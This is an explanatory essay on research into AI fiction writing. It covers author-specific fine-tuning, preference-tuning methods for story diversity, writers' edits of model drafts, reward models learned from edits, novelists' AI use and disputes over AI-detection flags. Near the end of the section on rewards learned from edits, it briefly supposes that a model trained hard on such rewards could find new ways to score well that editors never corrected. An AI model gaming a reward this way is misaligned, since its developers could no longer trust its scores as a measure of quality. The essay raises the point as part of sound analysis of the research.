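A ban list removes phrases, but the replacements still reflect the model's habits. More training can change those habits. FTPO does this for the tokens that begin overused phrases. Other researchers have trained models on published books or changed which stories preference tuning favours.

### Imitating fifty authors

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers and three chat models imitate 50 admired authors, among them Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. All but one of the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in writing, mostly at leading American programmes. For each author, a writer received 20 excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a passage the author had published. The writer wrote a new version of that passage in 200–450 words,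 for $75 and with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions.

For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, making a separate version for each author. They bought the author's books, split them into passages of 250–650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then trained the model to turn each description back into the published passage. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with a novelist's prose as the example answers. If a novelist had written the scene in which Daniel offers to cook eggs, the request in the training example would look something like this:

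> Write a 300-word excerpt about the content below, emulating the style and voice of this author. Mara asks Daniel how much the firm owes. He avoids the question and offers to make her some eggs.

The answer would be the scene as the novelist wrote it. The researchers kept the test passages out of the training data.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never saw their own work, and 131 college-educated people recruited online. They compared a human excerpt with a model's without knowing which was which. In some comparisons they chose the better-written excerpt, and in others the one closer in style to the original passage. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the majority chose the model's excerpt.

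| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Experts, closeness in style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay judges, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay judges, closeness in style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. The change was larger than the table shows, because GPT-4o won only 12% of the experts' quality comparisons before tuning, which was below the average for prompted models. According to the paper's abstract, the lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, but they were almost evenly split on the prompted models.

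Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report the comparison with 516 general readers in place of the 131. They give their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For closeness in style, the experts' odds ratio in favour of the tuned model was 8.16, which sounds as though they chose it eight times in nine. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the human. If p is the chance of choosing the model, that works out as:

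OR = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the experts chose the tuned model about 74% of the time. On quality, individual experts chose the prompted models about 27% of the time and the tuned one 58%, while general readers chose the prompted models about 57% of the time and the tuned one about 70%. The experts' individual preferences are milder than the table suggests because a majority vote exaggerates them. If three judges each favour the human excerpt 73% of the time and vote independently, it wins the majority about 82% of the time.

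### What the judges were looking for

Judges also had to explain their choices. Lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", though Wallace is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about point of view, characters' motives and particular images, and criticised passages that explained too much.

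The experts agreed moderately or better (kappa 0.41–0.67), but the lay judges hardly agreed (0.07–0.22). The lay percentages therefore average very different tastes. Tuning a model on that average would favour whatever tastes those readers share, such as a liking for clear, easy prose.

Some excerpts from the tuned models had voices that a chatbot would normally avoid. The imitation of Tony Tulathimutte was ribald and profane, and experts praised its idiosyncratic narrator. When prompted to imitate Junot Díaz, Gemini wrote poetic prose full of clichés, while the tuned GPT-4o used Spanish slang and insults. GPT-4o had already been through preference tuning, so further training can evidently overwrite its polite manner, even with little text. Tulathimutte had published only two books, while the researchers used 22 for Haruki Murakami. Across the 30 authors, the amount of text made almost no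 difference to how often readers preferred the model's writing.

However, tuning didn't make the prose plain. In the imitation of Marilynne Robinson, one sentence ends by describing a woman's absence as "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". An expert praised the sentence's rhythm. The phrase is much like the eyeball kicks in R1's stories, but the abstraction suits Robinson, who does write about longing and absence.

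### Clichés and detectors

Pangram, a program that detects machine writing, flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts, 3% of the tuned models' excerpts (one of 30), and none of the human excerpts. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the tuned ones.

Experts were much less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if the detector Pangram rated it as more machine-like. To find out why, Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 list possible clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers then independently marked the real ones, and they counted only those that both had marked. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's ratings and the experts' choices for prompted excerpts, but only 1.3% for tuned excerpts, which is indistinguishable from zero.

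They conclude that tuning changed the experts' minds by removing such quirks. That is plausible, but clichés account for only about a sixth of the link, and all three stylistic features they measured account for about a quarter, so most of what put the experts off is still unidentified. Adding clichés to the tuned excerpts and asking new experts to judge them would test more directly how much clichés matter.

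The researchers regenerated any tuned excerpt that left out part of the summary or copied wording from the original passage. GPT-4o then corrected grammar and spelling errors, along with "any other awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". If the human excerpts weren't edited the same way, copy-editing may explain part of the tuned model's narrow win on quality, though it is less likely to explain the much wider win on style.

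### From 450 words to a novel

Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that their results don't extend to long texts. A 100,000-word novel is about as long as 220 of the longest excerpts, which somebody has to plan and fit together. The median cost of tuning a model on one author and generating that much text was $81, but this covers only the raw text.

Readers may also favour polished prose when they judge short excerpts. In interviews after the experiment, one writer said that readers often rely on first reactions when a short piece has no context, and may then respond to whatever seems smoother. Another admitted looking mainly for readability. Over a whole book, a reader might come to value a rougher but less familiar voice.

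The summaries are a bigger limitation than the length. Each one gave the events of a passage by an acclaimed author in order, along with much of its emotional content. In the egg example, the summary already includes Daniel avoiding the question, so a model can write the scene well without having to generate the idea of the eggs. The experiment therefore can't show whether tuning on books would stop a model from reconciling its characters or sending them to a village festival.

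The test can't show whether the tuned models repeat themselves, because each wrote only one excerpt. A model tuned on one novelist could have its own favourite images and names, which a reader would notice only after several chapters. It might also give that novelist's voice to every character. Training on a novelist who writes distinct voices could help, but these excerpts were poorly suited to testing this because many had a single narrator and little dialogue.

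The "expert human writers" were weaker competition than that phrase may suggest. They had 20 excerpts from the author they were imitating, while the model had been tuned on that author's complete works. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA writers may not be very good mimics. They left the original authors' passages out of the quality comparison because judges might have recognised them or found them online. The results therefore show that readers preferred the model's imitations to these writers' imitations, which is impressive but is little evidence of how the model would compare with the writers' own stories.

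Chakrabarty and colleagues cite one large independent test, a blind quiz that the *New York Times* published in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and 54% preferred the AI passages. That majority is small, the readers chose to take the quiz, and the test again used passages rather than books. The quiz also came out six months before OpenAI's note on the communication style of its newer models, so it can't show whether the newer models' prose has improved.

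### Giving unusual stories more weight

Tuning a model on one author replaces its usual style with that author's. A developer who wants a general model to write many kinds of story has to train it differently.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, made a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO). They used stories from r/WritingPrompts, where several people often answer the same premise, and took readers' upvotes as the sign of a better story. For each story, they calculated its deviation, the average distance between it and the other stories from the same premise. They then multiplied each pair's contribution to training by the deviation of the winning story:

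L = −δ_w · log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here y_w is the winning story, y_l is the losing one, and δ_w is the winner's deviation. Everything after δ_w is the ordinary DPO loss, which falls as training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

Suppose three people write stories about Daniel's hidden debts. Mara forgives him over tea in one and on a pier in another, and in the third she drives off in the firm's van. The two reconciliations are 0.2 apart, and each is 0.8 from the van story. A story's deviation is its average distance from the other two, so the tea story's is 0.5 and the van story's is 0.8. If both have more upvotes than the pier story, ordinary DPO gives their two wins equal weight. The new version weights each win by the winner's deviation, so the van story's win counts 1.6 times as much. A strange story that readers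 dislike gets no extra weight, because the loser's deviation isn't used.

The method needs at least three stories per premise, because two stories are always equally far from each other. Quality fell when there were too few stories per premise, but Chung and colleagues found that a small change to the formula or better training stories could fix this. Their best model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, wrote stories about as varied as those in the human dataset and similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A test with human judges, which included ordinary DPO and GPT-4o, supported the results.

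The result is encouraging for such a small model. But the training stories were all written by people on Reddit, so "as varied as the human dataset" means as varied as the stories on that forum. Readers there also upvote jokes and twists, and a model could learn to vary its twists without learning to write a convincing quarrel.

### Choosing rare good answers over common bad ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO formula but changes which preference pairs go into it. When two answers are equally good, standard preference tuning keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the starting model, but Lanchantin and colleagues want the answers to become equally likely.

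The DivPO method has the model write many answers to a prompt, then scores them with a reward model. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group and answers near the bottom form another, and a setting called ρ sets how much of the range each group covers. DivPO then takes the most unusual answer from the top group as the chosen one and the most ordinary answer from the bottom group as the rejected one.

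Here is an invented set of endings for Mara and Daniel:

| Ending | Reward | Share of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mara forgives Daniel over tea | 10 | 45% |
| Mara drives off in the firm's van | 8 | 3% |
| Mara forgives Daniel on a pier | 6 | 30% |
| Mara calls Daniel remarkable and forgets the debts | 4 | 20% |
| A meteor destroys the office | 2 | 2% |

Developers who use DPO often pair the best answer with the worst, here the tea ending and the meteor ending. That pair teaches the model to write more of its most common ending and to avoid one it hardly ever wrote. The rewards range from 2 to 10, so with ρ at 30%, the top group covers rewards of at least 7.6 and the bottom group rewards of at most 4.4. DivPO chooses the van ending, the rarer of the two in the top group, and rejects the ending where Mara calls Daniel remarkable, the more common of the two in the bottom group. With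 ρ at zero, DivPO would also pair the tea ending with the meteor ending.

The researchers first had Llama 3.1 8B invent characters with a first name, a birthplace and a job. It called more than 10% of them Astrid. When each model was asked for 10,000 characters, GPT-4o used about 255 different first names. A version of Llama that kept generating new pairs during DPO training used about 1,160, and the equivalent DivPO version used about 5,200. But the reward checked only that the answer had the right format. In the Málaga experiment, models without their usual names used Hemlock and Zorvath instead, so some of the 5,200 may not be real names.

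The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO. That figure comes from a task in which the models only listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used 31 different words in 16 lists, with "witness" in 11 of them. The DivPO model used 58 different words, and its most common word appeared five times. The new words include "ethereal", "enigmatic", "obsidian" and "luminous", which some writers may find ornate.

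The researchers then had the original Llama model write a one-paragraph story from each list. With ρ at 30%, a set of 16 stories contained 814 different words on average, 15% more than the 708 for stories from the DPO model's lists, and the reward was about 2% lower. With ρ at 50%, the number of different words rose to 921, but the reward was about 7% lower than DPO's.

DivPO therefore improved the planning of these stories, and a model without DivPO training wrote them. This could be useful, since a company could train a small model to suggest unusual plots and have a better model write the prose. But the result is weak evidence that DivPO would make the prose more varied.

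### Different words, same emotional arc

A later comparison of training methods, *Creative Priming* (2026), finds that on the basic measures, every method appears to gain diversity at the expense of quality, or the reverse. One method raised diversity from 12.3 to 26 on a 100-point scale but lowered quality from 90.5 to 87.5. Another, DARLING, which aims to improve both, raised quality to 93.6 but lowered diversity to 11.7.

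The measures may also miss the kind of sameness that bothers readers. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines two features of stories that word counts don't capture, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both became less varied even when the training was designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference signal contains hidden preferences for certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies.

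The reconciliations over tea and on the pier show how this could happen. A program that compares words or subjects would count them as quite different stories, though the mood rises towards forgiveness in both. If the reward model gives that rise a high score, a method that rewards unusual wording will produce reconciliations in increasingly unusual settings.

### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

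Changes to preference tuning come too late to prevent losses during SFT, the stage that removed most of the conflict from Olmo's endings. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start with the base model instead. They treat writing an answer as two steps, choosing what it will be about and then putting it into words:

P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) · Q(y|x, z)

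Here z is a short description of the content, R is how often the model chooses each description, and Q is how it writes an answer from a given description. The sum covers all possible descriptions. SFT is meant to improve Q, but it also changes R, because the model learns to choose the subjects in its training examples.

Suppose half of the example stories take place in lighthouses, compared with one in a thousand of the stories in the base model's data. Ordinary SFT teaches the model to write polished stories, and also that half of all stories belong in a lighthouse. Annotation-anchored training, the method Springer and colleagues propose, tries to teach only the first lesson:

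1. While training the base model, the developers put a description before each document. It lists such things as the topic, the main action and the people involved.
2. During SFT, each example consists of a request, a description and an answer. The developers leave the description out of the loss, so the model learns how to write from it but gets no direct training in which description to choose.
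3. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes a description, drawing on the variety it learned as a base model, and then writes a story to fit.

Before writing any dialogue for the scene about the debts, the model might write "topic: business debt; action: departure; people: Mara, Daniel", which would commit it to having somebody leave.

To measure variety, the researchers had models continue "Once upon a time". Another model then gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including its location, genre and main character's name. They calculated the entropy of the labels:

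H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of stories with a given label. If a model sets its stories equally often in four places, the entropy of location is 2 bits. If it sets 85% in a lighthouse and 5% in each of the other three, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits.

In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models were generally less varied. Asking for several stories at once increased variety but did not close the gap. Springer and colleagues think larger models lose more variety because they fit a narrow set of examples more closely. In their own experiments, variety also fell as they added supervised fine-tuning examples. Skobelev and colleagues found that training on a wide range of human answers can increase variety.

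With annotations, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary SFT model and the base model. This roughly matches the best result given in the abstract, one-sixth of the diversity loss seen with SFT. Larger annotated models were also more varied than smaller ones, reversing the usual trend.

The main drawback is that the descriptions must be present when the base model is trained, so developers can't simply add the method to a finished chat model. The experiments also stop at SFT. If a developer then used preference tuning on whole answers, descriptions that led to high-scoring stories would become more common, and the narrowing could begin again. Leaving the descriptions out of that stage too might prevent this. Since the eight labels describe a story's content more than its sentences, a model could do well on them and still overuse stock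 phrases, such as characters letting out a held breath.

Other methods require less work from the developer. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains an existing base model further on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning, on the grounds that the later stage depends on what the base model can already do. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, teach a chat model to insert a marker that begins a freer passage, in which it writes more like a base model. People rated its writing more creative than the ordinary chat model's in 70.3% of cases, and the researchers report no loss of quality. However, West and Potts's readers often preferred a less original poem, so a higher creativity rating doesn't show that people liked the stories more.

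## What editors and novelists change in model drafts

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid 18 writers, who all had or were studying for a creative writing degree, to edit 1,057 paragraphs by chat models. The researchers logged the 8,035 edits they made, about eight per paragraph.

The researchers started from published paragraphs, 815 of them from fiction in *The New Yorker* and the rest from travel writing, food writing, personal essays and an advice column. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a question, such as what a character named Becky does when she is too keyed up to be hungry, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B answered it in about 200 words. Because the prompt already told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to focus on "nuance, simplicity, and subtext", the edits show which faults remain even when a user asks for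 good prose.

### Seven kinds of fault

In a preliminary round, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and labelled the faults in their own words, such as "fluff" or "show don't tell". The researchers merged about 50 labels into seven categories for the main round. The categories seem to have covered what the writers noticed, since the writers chose "other" for only 10 of the 8,035 edits.

| Category | Model's wording | Writer's version | Share of edits |
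|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | The sky "seemed to hover" | It "hovered" | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | A drunk man's words slur "like a sloppy melody" in a long sentence | Several short sentences, including "He laughed more loudly" | 20% |
| Unnecessary explanation | An expressway is "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | It "cast a long shadow" | 18% |
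| Cliché | Being alone "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "This time, though, she was alone" | 17% |
| Purple prose | A mother's sobs leave "a residue of weary resilience" | "She cried without relief" | Last three together: about 17% |
| Lack of detail | A doctor's fall begins with "whispered concerns among his colleagues" | A new opening about the injuries he treated | |
| Inconsistent tense | Snowflakes "began to drift" | They "drifted" | |

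The categories overlap. The sloppy melody could as easily be labelled purple prose, and "began to drift" is already in the past tense. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, about 57% of the text that one marked was also marked by another, but the figure fell to 23% when they also had to choose the same category. One writer marked a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" as a cliché and rewrote it so that the numbers stare. Another labelled the same words unnecessary explanation and deleted them.

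The three models had much the same faults, though GPT-4o wrote somewhat more purple prose and Llama explained more. Their quality scores were also close. The scores were on a scale from 1 to 10 and were adjusted because some writers marked far more harshly than others. Fiction averaged 4.5, while non-fiction averaged 5.2 for GPT-4o and Claude and 5.0 for Llama, a difference that could be due to chance. All three models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

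Writers corrected fewer clichés and awkward phrases in the paragraphs they rated highly than in those they rated poorly, but they made about as many edits for unnecessary explanation and lack of detail in both. Better wording apparently doesn't come with less over-explanation or better-chosen details.

Nobody edited the original *New Yorker* paragraphs in the same way, so the eight edits per paragraph don't measure how far the models fall short of published prose. Several of the writers said machine text needed more editing than human text, but an editor paid to improve a paragraph will usually find something to change.

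The seven categories also don't include flattery, repeated names or characters who sound alike. Those faults are hard to see in one paragraph, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that editing single paragraphs can miss problems of structure and theme.

### Why models cut better than they add

About 74% of the writers' edits replaced text, 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added to it. Most replacements kept the meaning, but some supplied a fact that the model had only hinted at. In one paragraph, a model described a woman getting "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The writer specified what was unsaid by adding that she hadn't told them her boyfriend was black.

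The researchers then tried to automate the editing. A model shown a few examples of the writers' edits marked and categorized the faulty passages in a paragraph. A model then rewrote each passage using a separate prompt with 25 examples from its category, and a program put the new versions into the paragraph. The best models' markings overlapped with a writer's by 46%, not far below the 57% overlap between writers.

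Twelve of the writers compared three versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing how the versions differed, and three of them ranked each paragraph's versions. Writers' edits came first 65% of the time and had an average rank of about 1.5. Models' edits averaged 2.0 and the unedited versions 2.5, so automatic editing helped, though less than writers' editing did.

For half of the paragraphs, the model received the passages that a writer had marked as faulty. Its versions still had an average rank of 1.99, the same as when it had to find the faults itself, so the main difficulty is writing better replacements.

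In one paragraph, a man "tips generously but modestly, as if acknowledging a pact of respect". The model changed this to tipping "generously yet with restraint, honoring a mutual respect", which only rewords it. The writer had him hand over his card and always leave 22%, which is a better detail because it suggests he has worked out exactly how generous he wants to be.

Models did best at correcting purple prose, which mostly requires simpler words. They did worst when a passage lacked detail, because they tended to add ornament. When asked to be more specific about a man who embodied his city's frustrations, a model gave him eyes like "a deep well of anger and desperation" and a face like a topographic map. Writers would probably do better to let the model cut and simplify, and to supply the details themselves.

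### Rewards learned from edits

Edits can also provide training data for a reward model. In ordinary preference tuning, a rater might compare a scene where Mara forgives Daniel with one where she drives away. The scenes differ in almost everything, so the choice doesn't show what the rater liked, and both may be bad. An edited paragraph differs from the original only where the writer thought it needed improvement.

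In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on an enlarged collection of 1,282 such pairs. The best was a fairly small model that learned both to pick the edited version and to predict the writer's 1-to-10 score for each paragraph.

They tested it on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five collections. On average across the collections, it matched the human choice 74.3% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 40.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. On a collection that paired human with machine writing, GPT-4o matched the experts' choice only 7.5% of the time. In a separate example, a language model rated machine prose above a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, citing the machine prose's "emotional depth".

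That one collection, on which the reward model scored 99.8%, raises its average from about 68% to 74.3%. On votes by ordinary users of a public chatbot ranking, the model scored 51%, no better than chance. Those votes may be noisy, but the result also fits the earlier split between expert and lay readers, and a developer who adopted this reward would be choosing the editors' preferences over those of lay readers.

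The researchers next had a fine-tuned model produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, the highest-scoring version, and a random pick from the versions that weren't discarded. The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random pick and 2.26 for the draft. The random pick was only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from using the reward model to choose among the versions.

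An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

Choosing among 20 versions optimises a reward much less strongly than training a chat model to maximise it. As with the purple prose in POLARIS, a model trained hard on rewards learned from edits might find a new way to score well that the editors never saw and so never corrected. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test this, and they conclude that their edited text is still far from expert quality.

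More detailed prompts improved the models' scores. With prompts of about 30 words, their median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With prompts of 150 to 200 words, the newer models reached about 7.0, while creative writing students who worked from the same details reached 8.6. The comparison with the students is doubtful, because the reward model is extremely good at telling human from machine prose and may have scored the students higher partly because their prose was human. The improvement among the models is easier to trust. But the longer prompts were often half to three quarters as long as the passage, so whoever wrote one had already done much of the work.

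### How novelists use the drafts

The pseudonymous South African novelist Coral Hart relies most on models for drafting. In *370 books in 20 months* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, Hart describes publishing 371 titles, many of them romances, since February 2025, more than four a week.

Hart first writes the concept, style, character details and an outline of each chapter, because a bare request for a book produces "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". Hart uses different models for different jobs, and finds ChatGPT good at dialogue but terrible at prose, Claude good at structure but poor at writing desire, and Grok useful for sex scenes. Hart's system once needed two or three prompts per paragraph but can now draft a whole book in one sequence.

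Hart says the first draft is generally not good. A model revises it for structure, then again for continuity, checking for dropped plot threads and changes in characters' eye colour. A human proofreader then removes any remaining "AI tells" and does some rewriting.

Hart answers critics by pointing to sales, which by Hart's own estimate have passed a million copies, or about 2,700 per title. That shows the books have readers, but not whether the method removes the faults, since many romance readers may not mind them. Hart also teaches the method to other writers and is about to launch software for them, which is a reason to treat the account with some caution.

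Other novelists use models much less. Philippe Jaenada, who won the Prix Goncourt in 2026, told French radio that he had used ChatGPT three times while writing the winning novel (Entangled Text, *Prix Goncourt winner Philippe Jaenada admits he used*, 2026). *Craft in the Age of AI* (Norman, 2026) describes online meetings of writers who use AI as an assistant. One session covered story structure, and another covered what a writer's voice is and how a lifetime's experience shows in a sentence. Norman also remembers a well-paid author whose books were full of errors because she wrote too fast and edited too little.

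These accounts rest on experience, and none compares results with and without the method. But experiments described earlier are relevant to several things a writer might try.

| Practice | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model samples of prose to imitate | Chakrabarty and Dhillon's fifty authors | Experts usually preferred human imitations to those of prompted models |
| Writing a voice sheet for each character | Xiao and colleagues' personas | Models kept to the descriptions unsteadily |
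| Stating what each speaker wants and hides | Yi and colleagues' villains | Models played deceitful characters poorly, even with a profile; nobody has tested stating the hidden aim |
| Drafting dialogue separately from prose | Lei and colleagues' two-stage scripts | Screenwriters scored them above Gemini's, but the system also had extra training |
| Cutting praise and closing summaries | The edits by Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers | Writers often cut explanation; the categories don't cover praise |
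| Using a base model | Li and colleagues' endings | More conflict, but erratic prose |
| Using a model tuned on fiction | Chakrabarty and Dhillon's tuned GPT-4o | Experts preferred it to human imitators in short passages |

Only the last of these has clearly beaten human competition, and only in passages of up to 450 words. A novelist can still get good results from the others by rejecting bad output and trying again, whereas most of the experiments tested whatever the model produced.

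### Revising a scene

The following scene, written as an example, takes place the morning after Mara learns about the debts. Peter, who lent the firm money, comes to the office. A chat model might write it like this:

> "You came," Daniel said, relief washing over him. "You've always been there for us, Peter."
>
> "You two built something special," Peter said. "I never doubted that."
>
> "Your faith means more than you know," Mara said quietly. "We'll make this right."
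>
> Peter smiled. "I know you will. Some things matter more than money."

The first change is to cut the praise and the moral at the end. Very little is left:

> "You came," Daniel said.
>
> "We'll make this right," Mara said.

The compliments were nearly the whole scene, so deleting them isn't enough. The characters need something else to talk about.

The second change is to decide what each character wants and hides. Peter wants his money back, and hides that he lent it without telling his wife, Jean. Mara wants to know how much Peter lent, and hides that Daniel never told her. Daniel wants Peter to leave before anyone mentions the sum.

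The third change is to replace general statements with specific facts. "Make this right" becomes eight thousand pounds, and Peter's faith in the firm becomes a bank statement that Jean will read on Sunday.

The fourth change is to make the characters' voices distinct. Mara and Daniel talk as they did when he offered her eggs, but Peter drops the beginnings of his sentences and talks about Jean to avoid asking for anything himself.

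The last change is to remove the labels on feelings, "relief washing over him" and "quietly", and give Peter an action that contradicts what he says:

> "Peter," Daniel said. "You'll have a coffee. It's only instant, strictly speaking, but—"
>
> "Can't stop. Jean's in the car." Peter stayed where he was. "She does the bank statements Sundays."
>
> "What statements?" Mara said.
>
> "Nothing to fret about. Eight thousand, wasn't it, Dan?"
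>
> "Eight," Mara said.
>
> "Or thereabouts," Daniel said. "Milk?"

A reader could still tell who is speaking with the names covered. No character says that Peter is frightened of his wife or that Mara has just learned the figure, but a reader can work out both. A compliment could have stayed if it had a purpose. For example, if Peter had come to borrow money, he might well have told them they had built something special.

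A model could probably make the first and last changes by itself, since both are mostly cuts. The tests of automatic editing suggest that the writer should supply the secrets and the bank statement. Even then, a model may have Peter announce what he is hiding, as Claude's Maeve did when she was supposed to be deceiving Erawan.

### When a publisher suspects a book

Readers now treat these habits as evidence of AI use, which gives writers another reason to remove them. In August 2026, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University lost a book deal worth more than $2 million after an editor accused him of using AI for parts of the book (KERA News, *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*, 2026). *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say that editors' imperfect detection software falsely flagged their work, and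 who wonder what triggered it.

It is hard to settle whether AI wrote a novel, as a dispute in November 2026 shows. Sara O'Keefe, a literary agent in Britain, had been offering publishers *Wild Horse Country*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, about a woman who inherits a mustang sanctuary in Nevada. According to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a British publisher ran the book through the detector Pangram, which flagged it as possibly written by AI. O'Keefe withdrew the book. The deals being cancelled reportedly include a two-book contract in Germany and offers from the Netherlands and Italy.

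O'Connor Mertens denies using AI and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote the novel herself (The Bookseller, *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*). In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reproduced on Substack, O'Keefe confirms that O'Connor Mertens shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plans, and says she categorically denied using AI when O'Keefe took her on. Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the book if two other detectors didn't.

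The Pangram score deserves to be taken seriously, because the detector perfectly separated human from machine writing on one of the collections that Chakrabarty and colleagues used. But those passages were 200 to 400 words long, and the chance that a flagged author used AI depends on how many authors use it as well as on the detector's accuracy in tests.

Suppose a publisher scans 1,000 manuscripts, 20 of which were written by chatbots. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980 would flag about 30 manuscripts, a third of them by innocent authors. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would flag about 21, one of them by an innocent author, so a publisher that cancels contracts over flagged manuscripts would still sometimes cancel an honest writer's.

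Stylistic tics are weaker evidence that a model wrote a text than a good detector's score. Models learned their stock phrases from human writing, and people still use them. A held breath or a hammering heart is ordinary in a love story. Finding several such phrases in one book adds less evidence than it seems to, because a novelist who likes one stock gesture probably likes others. People also pick up wording from what they read, and much of what they now read comes from chatbots. An editor who notices a tic has a reason to ask questions, but can't tell from the tic alone whether the author took the phrase from a model, another novel or no particular source.

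A lack of tics is equally weak evidence of who wrote a text. Hart's proofreader removes them before publication, and Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts by Chakrabarty and Dhillon's tuned models. Someone who wants to hide their use of a model can check for the known signs and remove them, while an author who wrote every word may not think to look for them.

Evidence of how an author worked is more useful than evidence of style. Dated drafts, notes and file histories can show a scene taking shape over months, although they can't rule out some help. A denial doesn't settle the matter either. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, the novelist Thélyson Orélien denied using AI after the Goncourt jury dropped his book, but his publisher later confirmed that he had used it. The publisher was in a position to know, whereas the public case against *Wild Horse Country* began with a score.
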